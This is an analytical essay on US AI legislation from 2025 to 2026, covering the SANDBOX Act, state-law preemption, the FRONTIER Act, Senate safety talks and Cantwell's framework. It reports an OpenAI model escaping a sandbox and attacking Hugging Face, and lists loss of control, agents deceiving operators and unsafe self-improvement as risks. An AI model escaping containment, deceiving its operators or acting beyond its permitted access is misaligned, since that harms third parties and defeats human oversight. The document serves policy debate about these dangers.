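In September 2025, Cruz released a framework for what he called light-touch regulation. Its five pillars were innovation and growth, free speech, preventing a patchwork of state and foreign rules, stopping harmful uses of AI such as scams, and human dignity. The first bill under it was the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which deals with federal rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz said the bill would give developers "room to create" while limiting risks to health and consumers. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, and Utah extended the idea to all industries in 2021.

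Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Waymo and Aurora asked under existing procedures to use flashing lights on the cab instead, and the trucking regulator refused in December 2024. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company making the same request would explain how it planned to reduce foreseeable risks, and the regulator would decide. If the regulator refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose decision would be final, according to Kraus.

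If OSTP grants the waiver, the company can operate without the rule for up to two years and then ask OSTP for as many as four renewals of two years each. With all four, it could operate without the rule for up to ten years, against the judgment of the agency responsible for road safety.

Under the waiver, companies would remain criminally liable for offenses it did not expressly cover. It would also leave in place people's existing rights to sue, Kraus explains, and it could not set aside a state law or an act of Congress. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, has asked for relief from the rule that lenders must explain why they turned down an applicant, which is hard to do if the lender's AI model is opaque. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles applicants to a statement of reasons, so waiving the regulation would not remove the basic duty.

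Two other parts of the bill might have a larger effect than any single waiver. OSTP could set up a fast procedure for waiving a particular regulation. Kraus notes that if the agency objected, OSTP could appeal the objection and then rule on its own appeal. OSTP would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could enact those changes by majority vote in both chambers, with no filibuster.

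Cruz is right that many rules assume a human operator and need updating. An appeal outside the agency also makes sense, because people blame regulators for accidents but rarely for products that never appear. However, OSTP is a small policy office that answers to the president and has no inspectors or safety engineers to check the agency's reasoning. An independent panel with technical staff would be a better place for the appeal.

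### The arguments over a national rule

The best version of the patchwork argument starts from the fact that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Building a different version for each state would cost a lot, so the developer will probably follow the rules of the strictest large state. California's legislators would then set rules for Texans, who can't vote them out. The White House made a similar argument in 2026, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

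Industry usually argues from numbers instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore mainly a forecast about adoption and is little guide to what state laws cost companies now.

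There is some evidence that rules slow small firms. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European tech businesses developing AI said that regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American developers. A startup also has fewer sales over which to spread its legal bills. But this argument is weak against the state laws on frontier AI, which apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. It is stronger against broad laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which put duties on ordinary businesses that used AI to make important decisions about people.

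Cruz's other main argument is that China could win the AI race. When he released his framework, he said the world would then risk "an order built on surveillance and coercion". Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that state laws would make America lose. Kraus points out that some measures meant to keep America ahead add rules, such as a bill to require location tracking in advanced chips. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and American companies still make the strongest models. One year is a short test, but this is evidence against any claim that the law has been crippling.

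Cruz often cites the early internet as a precedent. He told his committee in May 2025 that Congress had enacted "a ten-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998. The original moratorium ran for three years, and Congress later extended it. It covered taxes, and Congress passed a children's online privacy law the same year that put new duties on websites. The precedent therefore supports a short pause alongside federal rules better than it supports section 43201.

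Opponents reply that nothing would have replaced the state laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, predicted "a decade-long regulatory vacuum". Thierer answered that existing laws on civil rights, product defects and deceptive practices would still cover any harm from AI. He is partly right, and critics sometimes wrote as if AI companies would face no law at all. But Thierer was defending a pause on new state laws, while Guthrie's text also suspended ones already passed. The general laws also mostly work through lawsuits after harm has occurred, so they do little to make a company test a product before selling it.

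States also tend to move first on harms that people already face, including deepfakes and AI companions that children become attached to. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the moratorium to the decade in which lawmakers "stalled" on social media. Seventeen Republican governors also asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it.

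Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's 2024 act but supported a federal moratorium, preferably of two to four years. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Supporters of preemption can say that a state passed a law it had to replace, and opponents can say that its legislature fixed the mistake in two years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

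The case for preemption seems good when a state law regulates how companies build models and a federal rule of similar strength replaces it. The case is much weaker for laws on how a landlord or a school uses AI, since those uses are local and states have long regulated them.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

House Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said they were looking for support for new language, StateScoop reported. Trump backed the idea the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), the signers told the leaders of both chambers that they opposed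 any attempt to revive the moratorium. The defense bill passed without the language.

Trump then told the attorney general, in an executive order of December 11, to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money left over after network construction, which revived part of Cruz's plan without a vote. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state may still weaken its law to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

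The order also asked White House advisers for legislation, and on March 20 they published the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It proposed that Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a single national standard, "not fifty discordant ones", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Unveils National AI Policy Framework*. States would keep general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and control over zoning for data centers. The framework also recommended that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do. That is sensible, but it puts no duty on developers, and it would have been a weak replacement for a law like SB 53.

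Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption looked for something to offer. One idea was a federal law on children's online safety, which is popular in both parties. Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combined such a law with preemption. But a children's safety law can also override state laws. The version of the Kids Online Safety Act that an Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up in December 2025 would have done so, and Democrats objected. A trade on those terms would have displaced state protections for children as well as state AI laws.

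### The Great American AI Act and its successor

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, 2026 offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use and sell AI. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have sued to stop them.

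The most original part of the draft was its system of private audits. CAISI would license auditors, called independent verification organizations, and each large developer would have to hire one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the first audit would come within a year of enactment and others every six months after that. The auditors would see unredacted company material and judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed its own plan. But each developer would choose its own auditor, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence, but the draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they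 had approved.

The line between development and use would have caused trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would override California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The document described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a distinction the draft itself did not make.

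Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The legal think tank LawAI considered the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

On July 23, the sponsors moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that the clause blocks "new substantive obligations" but is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which already exist. A court would have to decide what "new" means. The bill also dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that states would lose their powers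 immediately and permanently, while the federal audit system would take years to build. Delaying preemption until the first auditors are licensed would fix the timing problem.

| Proposal | What states could not do | For how long | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforce most AI-specific laws | Ten years | None |
| Cruz's rewrite, June 2025 | Enforce such laws and take the broadband money | Ten years | None |
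| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions for children's safety and likeness laws | Five years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | No end date | Safety plans, incident reports, annual audits, and continuing outside assessment for the very largest |

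### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that blocks state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The SANDBOX Act has not become law either. Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

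The administration has continued trying to block state AI laws without Congress. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

In the House, Trahan's new outline of the FRONTIER Act, released on November 19, replaces the bill's ceiling with a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. As of November 29 the sponsors had not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide which laws count as more protective. A floor would guarantee some rules for frontier developers in every state, but companies would still face stricter rules in some states than in others, the variation they wanted Congress to end. Trahan's party will control the House from January, but any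 bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

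## What the committees counted as AI risk

Whether a federal AI law should let states set stricter rules depends partly on what the law is supposed to prevent. Members of the two committees used "risk" to mean four things. The first was harm to individuals, such as lost privacy, fraud, deepfakes and danger to children. The second was losing the technology race to China, and the third was the damage that regulation itself might do. The fourth was catastrophic harm from frontier AI, which includes help with building weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a system. Catastrophic harm was seldom the main subject in either committee before 2026.

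### Privacy first in the House

McMorris Rodgers wanted a national privacy law before any law on AI, and argued for this at an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing in October 2023. AI systems learn from data, much of it about people, so limiting what companies collect also limits what they can do to people with AI. Pallone agreed that privacy should come first, but wanted the law to cover algorithms too. Other subcommittees held hearings that autumn on AI in energy, communications and health care.

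The privacy argument works well for harms that depend on personal data, such as an insurer buying people's driving records. It applies little to frontier AI, because a privacy law wouldn't stop a model from learning to write malicious code from public software and textbooks.

The American Privacy Rights Act, which McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell released as a draft in April 2024, included rules on algorithms. It would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminated by race, sex, religion or disability. Large companies whose algorithms posed a serious risk of harm, for example in hiring or lending, would have had to assess their effects and send the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Developers would have had to evaluate such algorithms before using them, and people could have opted out of letting an algorithm make important decisions about them. The draft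 would also have overridden most state privacy laws and let people sue over some violations.

A new House draft on June 20 dropped the discrimination and algorithm rules to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still opposed the bill. McMorris Rodgers canceled the June 27 markup shortly before it was due to start. Two weeks later, Miller (2024), in *Transcript*, wrote that the bill had been "seemingly squashed" after losing its civil rights provisions.

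Guthrie changed the emphasis when he took over. In April 2025 he held a full committee hearing on AI's electricity needs, where the danger discussed was that the United States would run short of power and lose to China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, testified that data centers would require another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Five weeks after the hearing, the committee approved the moratorium on state AI laws.

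By the end of 2025, Energy and Commerce had returned to individual harm, this time to children. Its oversight subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots in November. In December, another subcommittee advanced 18 online safety bills, including one that would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not human.

### Scams, surveillance and intimate images in the Senate

Senate Commerce had started with similar concerns. In September 2023 Hickenlooper chaired a subcommittee hearing on AI transparency, which covered how people could recognize AI-generated content and what developers should disclose about their systems. He later sponsored the VET AI Act, the bill for guidelines on outside evaluation that the committee approved in July 2024.

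Cantwell's opening statement at the July 2024 privacy hearing, in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, is a good guide to what she then meant by AI risk. She described a Seattle man whose car insurance went up 21 percent because his car had been sending his driving data to brokers. Brokers were also selling data on military personnel for as little as 12 cents. She argued that AI made this worse because companies could use it to infer intimate facts about people and charge different customers different prices. She called AI in the wrong hands "a weapon", but her examples were a Russian bot farm and scammers who clone a relative's voice.

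In the two leaders' opening statements, Cantwell did not mention catastrophic risk, and Cruz mentioned it once, to complain of "hysterical doomsday prophecies". Ryan Calo, the law professor who testified first, did not raise it in his opening remarks. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for rules on catastrophic risk, had no witness at the hearing, though the committee printed its written statement in the appendix. Few mentions would be expected at a hearing on privacy, and three weeks later the same committee approved S. 4178, which included a testing program for weapons hazards. But Cantwell clearly did not explain AI to the public that summer in terms of weapons and cyberattacks. In December 2025 she was still naming frauds, scams and deepfakes as the harms, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025).

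The Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced in June 2024, was the one major AI law to come out of this work. At the July hearing Cruz called it "a tailored solution to a real problem" and spoke of the teenage girls and others harmed by fake explicit images. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of people without their consent. Offenders can get up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Energy and Commerce approved the bill 49–1, the House passed it 409–2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

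Free speech groups objected that the Take It Down Act's deadline would push platforms to delete lawful posts without checking them, and that the act gives the person who posted an image no way to appeal. This is a weakness, because a website risks a penalty for leaving an image up but not for taking it down. Cruz also chose the FTC to enforce the removal rule, though he had attacked the privacy bill for giving the agency too much power. He seems to have objected to open-ended authority, since the act gives the FTC one narrow duty.

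### The race with China, and regulation as a danger

Both parties feared losing to China, but they used that fear to support opposite policies. Cantwell used it to argue for a federal testing body. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* presented the Future of AI Innovation Act as a way to keep American leadership in a "global race". The committee's later *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* said the bill's voluntary standards would promote "robust long-term innovation". This language was partly meant to win Republican votes, but it also reflects a sincere belief that buyers at home and abroad will prefer systems tested to American standards.

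Cruz thought regulation would lose the race. He made the case in a March 2024 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, and repeated much of it at the July hearing. He told the committee that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now nearly 50 percent larger. He partly credited the Clinton administration's hands-off policy on the internet. The comparison is weak evidence for his conclusion because it also depends on population growth, exchange rates and changes in the European Union's membership.

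His other, better argument was that governments exaggerate risks, and that the resulting rules protect large companies that can afford lawyers from small ones that can't. Companies have often used regulation this way. In 2023, Altman asked another Senate committee for an agency to license powerful models. But he testified to Cruz's committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Large developers may well want whatever rules suit them at the time, which is a reason to distrust both their support for a rule and their opposition to it.

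Cruz also suspected foreign influence on American AI policy, and in November 2024 he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about it. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, and asked about compliance with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. It is fair to ask for disclosure, but knowing who funds a warning about AI doesn't settle whether the warning is correct.

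Cruz's amendments to S. 4178 followed from this view of risk, as did his push for the moratorium and then the SANDBOX Act.

### Catastrophic risk moves to the center in 2026

The change came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next week, Senate Commerce held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Cantwell spoke about the attack and AI that could design new pathogens. She wanted federal experts, including those at the national laboratories, to lead testing of frontier models.

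Cantwell also criticized proposals to let companies certify their own models. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a witness, agreed that a voluntary scheme did not match the scale of the problem. He said nobody in other fields accepts "paperwork" as the answer to a massive safety threat. He put equal weight on protecting hospitals, banks and other likely targets, which would help no matter which model an attacker used, including a foreign one that no American auditor had seen.

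The House's FRONTIER Act also covers loss of control, which it lists as a "critical safety incident" alongside the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Cantwell and Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also wrote to the director of national intelligence and the head of the White House science office about AI safety and cybersecurity, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

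In September 2026, even Cruz wrote on X that he was working on legislation to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", two years after he had called such dangers theoretical. He may have changed his mind, but he had another reason to negotiate, since the bill would also block some state AI laws.

### The Senate safety talks

Cruz was negotiating with Klobuchar and John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate. Klobuchar had already written the Take It Down Act with Cruz, and she and Thune had written the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, the 2024 bill that went furthest towards regulation.

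*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a proposal, still under negotiation, that centered on a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States would be unable to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon. Rozen's sources were Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

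Under a duty of care, Congress doesn't need to predict which precautions will work, but developers have to guess what "reasonable" means and may learn the answer only from a court after something has gone wrong. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, which would reduce the guesswork. Cantwell, who was outside the core group, argued that a meaningful law would have the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

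The talks quickly went badly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported progress. By the next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead", with Cantwell raising concerns in public. On September 16 a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a floor that left states free to go further. The letter, published by ARI (2026), the group Carson runs, warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which are best known for protecting consumers, children and families rather than for work on frontier AI.

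*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January. He was "frustrated by that".

### Cantwell's October 2026 framework

Cantwell released her own plan on October 7. It is a set of principles without legislative text. NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable" standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and those standards would be binding. The Senate Commerce Committee's release lists the dangers they must address:

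- cyberattacks carried out with AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control
- automated self-improvement, and agents that escape secure test environments

Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls, would get closer review. Open-source models would have their own standards. A covered model could not be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met the requirements, and government and outside experts would keep testing it.

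Developers would also have to tell the public about potential risks and their efforts to reduce them. They would have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The framework also covers children's use of AI, worker training, consequential decisions about people, and help for state and local governments in defending critical infrastructure. Cantwell had added catastrophic risk to her older concerns.

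A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call anonymously that checking whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may need national security experts. Outside testers, the aide said, might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division makes sense because weapons tests depend on classified knowledge, while much of the expertise on deceptive models is outside government. The public can rarely trace an explanation of AI policy to the committee's staff, even to an unnamed aide.

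The aide expected the framework to become one or more bipartisan bills. The aide raised civil or criminal penalties as possible, but said the enforcement mechanism would "have to come out during discussions". Leaving enforcement undecided is a large gap, since a developer that expects to earn billions from an early release could treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) described the framework as a bet that public anxiety and a changing industry would make Congress act. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, focused more on state law and argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode the patchwork of state laws. None of Cantwell's six headline principles mentions state laws, so she can still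 offer to override them in negotiations, which is her main source of leverage.

Roll Call had recently reported that Cruz wanted a different safeguard, a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, along with a federal answer to the patchwork of state laws. He probably meant something like the court challenges in the Senate talks, which would fit his long-standing distrust of regulators. Judges are well placed to stop an agency from blocking a model out of political spite. But they can't tell from legal argument alone whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, so they would need the kind of technical evidence Cantwell's audits are meant to produce.

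### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find serious, unknown flaws in widely used software. The model could help companies fix their systems or help criminals break into them. The developer's legal duties would depend heavily on whose proposal had become law.

| | S. 4178 (2024) | Cruz's framework (2025) | Cantwell's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
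| Testing before release | Developer may volunteer the model | No requirement | Independent audit against NIST standards |
| What could hold up release | Nothing in the bill | Nothing in the framework | Failing the audit |
| Telling the public about risks | No requirement | No requirement | Required |
| Reporting a safety incident | No requirement | No requirement | Required |

Under S. 4178, a developer could have taken the model to government testers, whose priorities included autonomous hacking, or released it immediately without that testing. Cruz's 2025 framework would have relied on existing law, which makes it a crime to use the model to break into a computer. His SANDBOX Act would let the White House waive federal rules, but it would make no difference here because no federal rule prohibits releasing such a model.

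The bill that Cruz was negotiating in 2026 might have gone much further, with a duty of care and a government power to block release. It's unclear whether it would have covered this model. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats in his description, as did the Senate aide in examples to Rozen, while Cantwell mentioned cyberattacks, including in her framework. A definition limited to biological and nuclear weapons would leave out cyberattacks, the harm that had pushed Congress to act that summer.

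Cantwell's framework deals with the model most directly, but a bill would still have to define release and address what happens before it. The safest way to introduce such a model is probably to give it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. If that counts as a release, waiting for a full audit could leave the flaws open for longer. An audit at the end of development also would not prevent a model from escaping during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did. Cantwell's principles call for standards on development as well as deployment, but a bill that kept only the audit would not address that danger.
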